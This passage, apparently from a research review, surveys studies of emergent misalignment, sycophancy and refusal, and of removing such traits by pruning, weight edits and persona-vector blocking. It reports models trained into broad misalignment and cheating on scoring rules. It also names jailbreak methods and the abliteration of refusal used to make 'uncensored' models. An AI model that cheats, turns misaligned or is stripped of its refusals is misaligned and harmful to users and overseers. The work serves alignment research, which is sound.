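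The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a scoring rule, each with an inoculation instruction. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were good answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Mixing in good answers to math problems instead had no such effect.

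A model trained on good examples could therefore learn to behave well only in situations like those examples. If we trained our model only on dialogues in which the assistant defends facts, it might still give in when the subject is a user's poem or business plan.

### Why a few good examples can seem to be enough

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on a small number of good examples. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, and they describe the one remaining case as ambiguous. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. One reason may be that the narrow training mostly strengthens a villainous character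 the model had already learned in pretraining, which a little good training can weaken.

This is compatible with conditional misalignment because Wang and colleagues used 44 general questions without cues from the insecure-code training. Dubiński and colleagues also found that good examples nearly eliminated misalignment on such questions. They suggest that harmful training both shifts the model's general behavior and teaches it to behave badly in contexts like those in the training data. A few good examples can reverse the general shift without fully undoing the bad behavior in those contexts.

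Wang and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own models. The one they corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one they corrected with secure code, though both did well on the general questions. They suggest that good examples from another domain mainly suppress the spread of the bad behavior, while examples from the same domain reverse more of the original training. They also caution that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

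The remedy was less effective in a smaller model. When He and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of secure code, 4.6% of its answers were still misaligned. The rate rose to 16.8% after 18,000 more examples of insecure code. That is lower than the original model's 26.5% but ten times the rate with PEARL.

Such experiments are also sensitive to superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it then seemed immune to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice misaligned the model again.

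### What makes a suppression last

The best method depends on the model and the behavior. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning did equally well after 500 new examples of cheating, but ordinary fine-tuning did better after 2,000. He et al. think this is because its examples targeted the hint directly. Reinforcement learning without preparatory fine-tuning left the same model cheating on 74.8% of questions and cut its accuracy without a hint from the original 53.8% to 25.1%. With preparatory fine-tuning, cheating fell to 1.3%, but accuracy was still only 40.8%, compared with 49.7% for PEARL.

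Later training can also repair such damage. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the damaged model answered 50.8% of questions correctly and cheated on only 5.2%. Further training therefore does not always undo a suppression, and sometimes completes it.

The breadth of the trait seems to matter too. PEARL's advantage was largest for emergent misalignment, where ordinary fine-tuning has no single cue to target. After unrelated training, only the cheating increased. This could be because broad traits are less likely to return by themselves, or because both organisms drifted toward the behavior of the original model, which often followed hints and almost never gave misaligned answers. An experiment with a broad trait that the original model already had would help to separate the two explanations. Sycophancy would be a good candidate, because many released models already have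 it.

An AI that edited itself and then continued to learn would face the same test. Training on mathematics might do little to revive its sycophancy. But repeating the later stages of training, where the habit of backing down seems to arise, could teach the AI that habit again even if the edit had removed it completely.

The model would also have to find the cues that trigger any remaining sycophancy. Dubiński and colleagues could find the conditional behavior because they had chosen the harmful data and knew which cues to try. A model usually has no access to the data that made it sycophantic, so it would have to guess the cues. It would also need to repeat its tests after each round of training.

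## Can a broad trait be cut out without the abilities around it?

Suppressing a trait may weaken a model's other abilities, even if the suppression lasts. Emergent misalignment is the best test case because it is a broad trait that researchers can create on demand. They have prevented it almost completely by blocking certain features during training, in one case with little loss of the narrow behavior they were teaching. Attempts to remove such a trait from a finished model have mostly failed, but the main study of this did not try its most promising edit.

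### How a narrow lesson changes general behavior

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the original experiment in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazi ideology or recommending crimes. GPT-4o never gave such answers before the fine-tuning. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time.

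Training a network to write insecure code can also make it give harmful advice, which suggests that the two behaviors share something in the network. If they were stored separately, training on one would not affect the other. A trait that spreads across topics when training adds it may also be hard to remove from one topic alone.

The shared part may be a representation of the speaker's character. Someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways too, and a network trained on text by many authors could have learned this. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for example for a class on security. That model did not become broadly misaligned on the usual test questions.

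Later results weaken this control. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers when a question contained cues from the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers more often after training on the classroom version (4.5–8.0% of the time) than after training on the ordinary insecure code (1.8–5.2%).

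There is better evidence that the model has the bad character before the bad training begins. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains very little information about how a villain talks, so most of that information must already have been in the model. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so safety training isn't needed to create the link between topics.

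### Directions for character traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are trait directions of the kind used for steering. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), researchers derive them from trait descriptions and can also use them to detect changes in a model's character caused by fine-tuning. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that a model's position along an "evil" vector tracked how evil its answers were.

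Wang and colleagues found similar directions without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then steered the model with each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

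This shows that the feature helps cause the behavior, but not what a model would lose if the feature were permanently removed. The same feature might also help the model write a convincing villain or recognize a threat.

### Can a model learn only the narrow behavior?

A model trained on bad financial advice could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned in other areas. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that this narrow solution exists but that fine-tuning produces broad misalignment by default. Nadaf, who cites their work, suggests that broad misalignment is easy to reach because the model contains a ready-made character.

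Ordinary changes to training do little to favor the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved general alignment while fitting the training data equally well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern across five models from several families. If p_in is how often a trait shows on the topic used for training, and p_out is how often it shows on another topic, then approximately

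Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved models along the same line. These changes could reduce the spread only by making the models learn less of the trait.

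Choosing which layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. When the researchers trained models on bad medical advice and tested them on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Suppose the rate of unsafe advice rises from 50% to 84% on medical questions and starts at 10% on do-it-yourself questions. The do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and about 18% with the shallower one.

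Sycophancy, by contrast, spread to other topics whichever layers the researchers updated. A model trained to flatter users who asked for legal advice flattered users about as often on finance, security and sports. This suggests that an edit to our model using examples from one topic might carry over to others. But Mukherjee and colleagues added sycophancy to models and did not try to remove it. They also varied the topic rather than the kind of sycophancy, so their result doesn't conflict with the earlier evidence that different kinds have different origins.

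A model can sometimes learn a narrow task without the broad trait if training stops early. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on the task. It failed for bad medical advice, where the broad trait appeared early and could not be separated from the task.

The best evidence that a model can learn the narrow behavior alone comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and identified 20 features that controlled the resulting misalignment. They then went back to the original model and repeated the training with an added penalty. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

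max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the original. The penalty applies only if training makes the feature more active than it was before, so the model can still use the feature as much as it always did. Features that decline as misalignment grows get the opposite penalty.

The penalty reduced broad misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. The models' success at the narrow task of giving bad advice on the topic they had trained on fell by only about 4%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked for all six datasets, though the researchers had found them using financial advice alone. Penalizing random features did not have this effect.

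When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty. The model had apparently started using other features in the same layer or in earlier layers. Penalizing some of those features as well kept misalignment lower. So the trait can be separated from the narrow behavior, but the model can still produce it through other features when 20 are blocked.

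### Blocking a persona during training

Nadaf tried to block the character more completely and found a much higher cost. The study uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a hidden state of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf extracted the persona from the model before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral instruction.
2. It then reads this answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The words of the answer are identical both times.
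3. Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves the effect of who the model has been told is writing.
4. Repeating this for 12 questions on a topic gives many such differences, and the four directions that best summarize them form a persona subspace.

Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, then compared pairs of the resulting subspaces by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. This gives 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The average across topics was 0.51, while random subspaces would score about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across topics (0.80), so a high score alone doesn't show that a subspace represents character. But the shared persona directions overlapped only 0.18 with the shared style directions, so the persona is mostly distinct from writing style.

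For the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from the hidden state h at three middle layers:

h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

The columns of Q are the persona directions for that layer. This is like the direct edit from the first section, except that it changes activations, while ordinary training changes the weights. Nadaf switched the block off before testing, so the results show how training had changed the weights while it was on.

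The block reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 27.7% to none out of 2,100. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. After a second pass through the training data with the block in place, only 0.02% of answers were misaligned. A separate test supports the claim that this subspace carries the trait. Adding its main direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, while a random direction of the same strength had no such effect.

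The random subspace is an imperfect control because the model uses it much less than the persona subspace, so blocking it disturbs normal processing less. Nadaf did not run a control with a subspace that the model uses about as much as the persona subspace. Answers became more coherent with the persona subspace blocked (96 on a 100-point scale, compared with 86), which is evidence against general damage, but the study did not test the blocked model's general abilities.

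The block also eliminated the behavior that the training was meant to teach, cutting the share of reckless answers to financial questions from 90.2% to zero. The narrow behavior may be inseparable from the broad trait, but this result can't establish that, because Nadaf scored both on the same 100-point alignment scale, with a cutoff of 50 for financial questions and 30 for the rest. Anything that raises alignment scores on all questions will therefore lower both rates.

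Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test is more informative because they checked directly whether the model still gave the bad advice it had learned. Their penalty also interfered less, since it let features stay as active as they were in the original model. Nadaf's block removed all activity along the persona directions, including any the model normally uses. The heavy damage may therefore come partly from the blocking method. However, the two studies used different models, and nobody has compared the methods on the same one.

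### Editing after the trait has formed

Both methods prevent a trait from forming, but our model would have to remove a disposition it already has. Nadaf's results are much less encouraging for that case. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions.

| Intervention | Without it | With it | With a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the persona in the activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
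| Keep weight updates from writing along the persona directions | 26.7% | 26.6% | not tested |
| Block the persona in the activations of a finished model | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

Blocking the persona after training, while the misaligned model was running, removed only about 36% of its misalignment. Nadaf can't tell whether the trained model has other ways to express the trait or the block works less well when the model hasn't trained with it.

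The second row shows that weights and activations need to be treated separately. Nadaf constrained the updates to two kinds of weight matrix so that they couldn't write along the persona directions, but the model still became misaligned. Weight changes that don't write along those directions can still make the persona more active, for example by changing what triggers existing weights that do.

Nadaf also made three direct edits to weights:

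1. **Removing the trait but sparing portrayal.** Nadaf found a direction for *being* a misaligned assistant, subtracted the part it shared with *quoting* a villain, and removed the rest from six weight matrices. The preference for misaligned answers fell slightly, but the preference for portraying bad characters fell by at least as much.
2. **Undoing part of the fine-tuning.** Nadaf took three misaligned models and deleted the persona component from the weight changes that had made them so. This component was only about 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
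3. **Clearing the persona from the weights.** Nadaf removed the persona directions from what six matrices of the original model could write, then added the main direction back to the activations. Misalignment began to rise at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona again, about 97% of it lay inside the space that the edit had cleared.

The persona was still present in the activations after the edit because the edit changed matrices in only three of the 48 layers, and the others could still write along the same directions. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the persona grew back, since no training took place after the edit. Adding the direction back by hand is also a hard test for this edit to pass, because the edit limited what some layers could write but left later layers able to read the persona and respond to it as before.

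Another weakness of all three edits is that they removed directions found in the activations from the output of weight matrices, where those directions have little to do with how fine-tuning creates the trait. The weight changes in misaligned models are concentrated in eight other directions, which Nadaf calls the write core. About 17% of a new fine-tune's changes to the relevant weights fell in this core, roughly a hundred times the share expected by chance. Nadaf did not try the obvious next edit, which is to remove the write core from a finished model.

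Another untested option is to calculate which weights control the persona. If u is a persona direction and h the hidden state, then r = h · u measures how active the persona is. The gradient of r with respect to the weights shows which small changes would make the persona less active, so an edit based on it would at least target the weights that produce the signal. Nadaf notes that computing the gradient takes only one backward pass (the standard calculation used in training) per test question.

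The failed edits are therefore evidence against one way of editing weights, but they don't show that the trait is impossible to remove. They also come from a single author, Nadaf, who tested one model and judged the edits by the probabilities of prewritten answers, without grading any new ones. The evidence that blocking works during training is somewhat broader. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the same kind of block on models of two other sizes, and that misalignment fell in both. But when they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training, instead of blocking it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%.

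### Portraying a trait and having it

A model without a malicious disposition should still be able to write a murderer's dialogue, explain how a scam works or predict what a liar will do. These capabilities require some representation of bad character. If the disposition uses the same representation, removing the disposition could damage the capabilities too.

Nadaf's evidence for such damage comes from another experiment, which kept fine-tuning from changing the weights along the write core. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers only a little, from 22.6% to 20.9%, but it had a much larger effect on a test of portrayal. The test asked for things like a villain's dialogue and compared the log-probability of a good in-character answer with that of a refusal. The average difference fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Protecting a random set of directions instead left it at 9.56.

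The typical odds in favor of the in-character answer fell from about 11,000:1 to about 33:1, but the model still strongly favored playing the part. The test measures both willingness and ability to play a villain, so a model that had become more likely to refuse would score lower even if it could write villains just as well as before.

Nadaf also gives no score for the original model. Training on reckless advice may have made the model more willing to portray bad characters, in which case the constraint could have prevented that increase without removing any ability the model had before. Nadaf tested the constraint only at full strength. A weaker version might show whether misalignment can fall without reducing the model's ability to portray such characters.

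The first of the three edits is weak evidence that being misaligned and portraying a villain are partly separate. The direction for being misaligned hardly overlapped with the directions for quoting a villain, and about 99% of it remained after Nadaf subtracted the shared part. Removing the main portrayal direction lowered the portrayal score by 0.80 but the misalignment score by only 0.05. Removing the misalignment direction, which would be the useful edit, was not selective. Harmful fine-tuning had raised the misalignment score by about 30, so all these effects are tiny by comparison.

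Sturgeon, Africa and Black found a clearer difference in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) by looking at what models represent as true. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to test whether the model represented those claims as true. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, role-play training raised the claims' scores by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, scores for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

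The models' behavior showed a similar gap. When challenged, the role-playing model defended its character's false beliefs 14% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its false statements 56% of the time. The models were challenged on different statements, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Still, a model can evidently play a character convincingly while most of its own beliefs about the world stay the same.

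How far a role changes a model may depend on how the model came to adopt it. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more intensive method, which trains a model on a character's worldview and on self-descriptions written in character. This model defended the character's beliefs 62% of the time, and its representation of truth moved by 0.12. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites other work in which a model's representations of truth and of its own preferences did depend on the character it was playing.

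*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives some evidence that a trait can be separated from knowledge about it. In strategic games, the directions for Qwen2.5-7B's own behavior were partly separate from those for the behavior it expected of others. A model that could change only the directions for its own behavior could become more honest without becoming naive about liars.

Our model would need this separation too. After removing its sycophancy, it should still be able to write a flattering courtier in a play and notice flattery in someone else's letter. It would also need to recognize sycophancy in its own answers to check whether the edit had worked. None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps these abilities after it stops flattering people.

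## Which dispositions have been removed with little damage?

Nadaf's edits failed to remove a bad character, but other researchers have sharply reduced harmful answers, sycophancy and lying on command by changing the weights of trained models. In the best cases, the models kept most of their performance on general benchmarks. The edits mainly damaged related behavior, such as giving ordinary financial advice or accepting a valid correction.

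### Zeroing the weights behind harmful answers

Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests, but tricks called jailbreaks can often make them comply. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that produce the harmful answer once refusal has failed. They scored weights as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy, but used harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of the model. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks.

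For example, suppose a weight is 0.02, and the natural logarithm of an answer's probability rises by 5 for each unit that the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero would lower the logarithm by about 0.1 and make the answer about 10% less likely.

Orgad and colleagues zeroed only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights in three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring weights made up 0.004% of the total, so most of them apparently mattered for ordinary tasks too and were left unchanged. They don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. The weights they zeroed are necessary for many harmful answers but can't produce one without the rest of the model.

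They measured harm with an automatic score from 0 to 1, which is high only if an answer gives specific, usable information. When they wrote the first words of a compliant answer and let Llama continue, pruning lowered its score from 0.55 to 0.04. The table shows the average score before and after pruning for three other ways of getting past refusals.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
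|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| A prompt with 256 examples of compliance | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

The edit worked less well when the researchers both disabled refusal and supplied the start of the answer. Llama's score then fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. But the results show that pruning does more than strengthen refusal, because with refusal disabled, the pruned models often produced repetitive or meaningless text where the originals would have given instructions.

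Zeroing random weights of similar size had no effect. Zeroing weights that the researchers found using only one kind of request, such as requests for malware, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The edit therefore affected something general, as an edit to a disposition should. The pruned models lost the harmful behavior but kept much of the knowledge behind it, which fits a disposition better than a capability, the term Orgad and colleagues use.

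Retraining confirmed that the models still had the knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, and 30 examples could hardly have taught the models so much about so many topics. Some of the new answers, however, were written as instructions but had little usable content. By the standard of the earlier sections, this is closer to suppression than removal.

General abilities declined a little. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B, and both models' average scores on reading and reasoning tests fell by four or five points. Instruction-following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

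This extra caution was severe on some topics. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2.3% to 70.1%. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B still answered nearly all of these questions but apologized first in 73% of its replies, which it had never done before. It also refused 99% of requests to explain *why* something was harmful, up from 1%. When the researchers supplied the first few words of the explanation, it could still give a reasonable one, though a judge's average rating fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5.

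### Why harmful answers were separable and facts were not

Training after pretraining seems to have made the weights behind harmful answers more separable. Orgad and colleagues measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers before trivia accuracy fell by more than five points. The reduction was 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 48% in the pretrained-only version.

The researchers tested pruning on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. They disabled refusal and allowed a loss of up to ten points on trivia. Pruning reduced harmful answers by 38.5% after the stage that trains the model on example answers, and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers to worse ones.

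The later versions also had more training of every kind, so safety training may not be the cause. Mistral-7B-Instruct is a useful comparison because it had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and its reduction was only 39.7% under the same conditions. But the pretrained Qwen models were already easy to prune. They also refused some requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal. Orgad and colleagues think safety training is the most likely explanation but say a controlled experiment is needed to confirm it.

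One possible reason is that safety training repeatedly contrasts harmful requests with ordinary ones. Learning to respond differently to the two may lead the network to handle them with different weights. The edit did the most visible damage to financial advice, which lies near the boundary between them, since models learn to refuse some financial requests and answer others.

Harmful answers were also easier to separate from general ability in larger Qwen2.5 models. They were inseparable at 1.5 billion weights, separable with considerable damage at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. This is encouraging for self-editing by large models, although harmless fine-tuning undid more of the edit in the 32-billion-weight model than in the smaller ones.

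The method failed to isolate factual knowledge. When the researchers zeroed the weights it identified as responsible for correct trivia answers, the model's ability to produce harmful answers declined roughly in step with its factual accuracy, perhaps because both depend on general machinery for language and recall. The method can therefore separate only some behaviors from the rest of a model.

### Removing a capability with a small trained change

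A different kind of edit separated several capabilities from general ability. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained a small change to the weights of Llama-3.2-1B instead of setting weights to zero. For each weight matrix W, the new matrix is

W′ = W + c BA

where c is a fixed number and B and A are narrow matrices, so that the change can read only two directions of the input and write only two directions of the output. Training adjusts B and A to reduce

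log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

until the model can no longer tell the two apart. A penalty on the edit's output for ordinary text keeps other behavior stable, and two more penalties keep the change small and sparse.

The researchers did this separately for translation, common sense, moral reasoning, analogies and a grammatical task about who did what to whom. Accuracy on the targeted tasks fell by 20 to 43 percentage points. Average accuracy across 24 tasks, with about 50 questions each, was 50% before the edits and 47% to 50% afterward. The eight comparison methods, which find important components and add noise to them, mostly removed less of the targeted ability and did more damage. On the grammatical task, several left the model barely able to do anything else.

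However, a drop of 20 points leaves much of a capability in place, and the average could hide serious damage. If an edit lowered accuracy on one neighboring task by 24 points and left the other 23 unchanged, the average would fall by only one point. The main experiments also did not test whether further training restored the lost accuracy. An edit that makes right and wrong answers equally likely may well leave the knowledge in the weights.

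Fu and colleagues' results still give reason to doubt that the failure with trivia proves knowledge can't be separated. Zeroing a weight removes everything it does, while training can change the same weights in ways that preserve their other uses. The two studies tested different abilities in different models, so they don't show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

### What sycophancy pruning spared

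The sycophancy edit from the first section was much smaller than the edit against harmful answers. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights, which reduced sycophancy even under kinds of pressure they had not used to find those weights. For example, when users challenged an answer Llama had already given, it gave in 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 38.1% to 14.8%.

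The models could also still learn from a prompt. One test replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with meaningless words, so that the model had to work out their meaning from a few examples. Llama's accuracy fell only from 90% before the edit to 88% after it. The loss was therefore specific to claims about the right answer and did not extend to all new information.

How selective the edit was depended on the model. The researchers measured how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported (the logarithm of the odds in favor of that answer). This table gives the average shift before and after pruning:

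| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A user suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| A reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the edit reduced the influence of users' false suggestions by 35% and of their valid corrections by 53%, so it weakened the useful behavior more than the unwanted one. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%. The method and the number of weights edited were the same in both models, so the difference suggests that the connection between these two behaviors depends partly on how each model happened to be trained.

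The search also protected only the behavior in its list of ordinary examples, which included factual questions and general instructions but no corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues left these out on purpose to test whether the edit would affect them. For a precise edit, the list should include them. That might not be enough, since about a third of the weights were the same for both behaviors, but the study doesn't show the best that pruning could achieve.

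### Editing out lies told on command

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to stop models from lying when a prompt orders them to. Their method needs no training and no gradients. They asked a model the same 25 questions with instructions to answer falsely and then truthfully, and recorded how active each input to a weight matrix was in the two cases. By default, each weight w then gets the score

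|w| · (0.27 n_false − 0.73 n_true)

where n_false and n_true are the average activity of the input that w multiplies. The score is positive only if that input is at least 2.7 times as active when the model has orders to lie. In each matrix, the researchers weakened, deleted or reversed the 4% of weights with the highest scores, choosing the strength separately for each model. This is thousands of times the share of weights that Orgad and colleagues zeroed, though many of the changes had almost no effect.

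Across five small models, the average rate of honest answers when told to lie rose from 63.0% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. An answer counted as honest if it matched what the unedited model says when asked plainly. Llama-3.1-8B changed the most, from 31.0% to 87.7% on the first benchmark.

The side effects were larger than those of pruning. The researchers tested the models, without telling them to lie, on exam questions the models had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 12.9 points on average, compared with 3.4 points after a random edit. In Llama, it fell from 92.4% to 60.5%. Scores on an instruction-following test fell by about six points on average. One reason may be that the scoring rule compares lies only with truthful answers to the same questions and has no separate step to protect weights needed for other tasks.

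The edit also made Llama worse at fiction. Its compliance with requests to play a character who believes something false fell from 98% to 54%. When it didn't comply, it rarely refused outright but corrected the false claim, for instance by having the character admit the mistake. Such damage to portrayal was hard to establish in the persona experiments, but this test compared the edited model with the original.

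The edit did not make models honest in general, since it had no effect on lies that a model tells because of some other incentive. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also found that their separate edit against sexist answers, built without any prompts about lying, made Llama more honest when ordered to lie. Both edits apparently weakened obedience to certain kinds of orders. A model that relied on the first benchmark alone could conclude that it had removed its dishonesty when it had mainly become less obedient.

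### What else changes when refusal goes

Refusal once looked like the best example of a disposition researchers could isolate. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in open chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and that removing it seemed to do little damage to the models' capabilities. People have since published many "uncensored" models with this direction removed. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether such models differ from the originals in ways unrelated to refusal.

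The study used two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, each with and without refusal. Each version played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' reports and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall in the coming week. The four versions made 21,600 predictions in total, covering 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five answers per case. The original models never refused the task, so fewer refusals could not explain any difference between the versions.

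Both models were more optimistic after refusal was removed, predicting a market rise more often by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Both versions of each model read the same reports, and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market doesn't fully explain it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma, a tiny but statistically significant change, and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If the models had simply become less inhibited, we would expect both to sound more confident. When asked to argue against their own decision, both used fewer words expressing uncertainty, but their decisions were about as consistent as before when Fafuła repeated the same case.

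Damage to general ability is an unlikely explanation. Every answer had the required format. Qwen followed the detailed instructions as well as before, but Gemma's answers became somewhat less specific. None of the four versions showed any skill at predicting the market.

The study includes many decisions, but they cover only one role, one language and 18 weeks, and one developer made both modified models by a method that is not fully public. The extra optimism might be a more general positivity. The study also had no comparison with an equally large edit in an unrelated direction, so the shift may not be specific to refusal. But the results do show that these modified models differ from the originals in more than refusal.

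Orgad and colleagues found another side effect when they removed refusal from Qwen2.5-14B. With one method, the model's trivia score did not change, but its explanations of why requests were harmful dropped in quality from 5.0 to 3.7 out of 5. A more aggressive method lowered their quality to 2.4. When asked what was wrong with a request to pirate software, the model replied that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

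### Why did pruning stop emergent misalignment when persona edits failed?

Orgad and colleagues also used pruning against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on bad advice, collected its answers to new questions on the same topic and used those answers to find the weights responsible. They then zeroed those weights in the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice.

Broad misalignment fell substantially in all three models and for all three topics (medicine, extreme sports and finance). The pruned models gave bad advice on the training topic about as readily as unpruned ones, so they had learned the narrow behavior but generalized it less. Pruning the weights found with one topic usually also reduced misalignment from another, while zeroing random weights did not help. The main damage was to Qwen2.5-14B, which became much worse at programming after pruning with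 the extreme-sports data.

This seems to contradict Nadaf, whose weight edits barely affected the trait. Both studies used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice, so neither the model nor the topic explains the difference. It may come from how they chose what to edit. Orgad and colleagues scored each weight by its effect on misaligned answers and searched every layer. Nadaf removed persona directions from the output of a few matrices, and these edits largely missed the weight changes that fine-tuning makes.

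Timing is another possible explanation. Orgad and colleagues edited the model before the harmful training, so their experiment tested prevention. Nadaf made one edit after that training and tested another by adding the persona back to the activations. The studies also differed in how they measured success, with Orgad and colleagues grading new answers and Nadaf comparing the probabilities of prewritten ones.

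Zeroing the same weights after the harmful training would test this directly. If misalignment still fell, the choice of weights would be the better explanation; otherwise, timing would be. The pruning result agrees with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's finding that a model can learn bad advice without a bad character when researchers intervene before or during training. Only the results on harmful answers and sycophancy show that pruning can weaken a disposition the model already has.

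### What makes a disposition separable?

These results suggest that a disposition is easier to remove when training has contrasted it with the behavior worth keeping. Safety training shows a model many harmful requests that it should refuse alongside ordinary ones that it should answer. Training that rewards agreement may not distinguish good objections from bad ones, in which case it puts little pressure on the network to handle them separately. This could explain why harmful answers and sycophancy differ in how easily they can be removed, even though both depend on the later stages of training. The explanation is inferred from a few models, and nobody has tested it by varying only the contrast.

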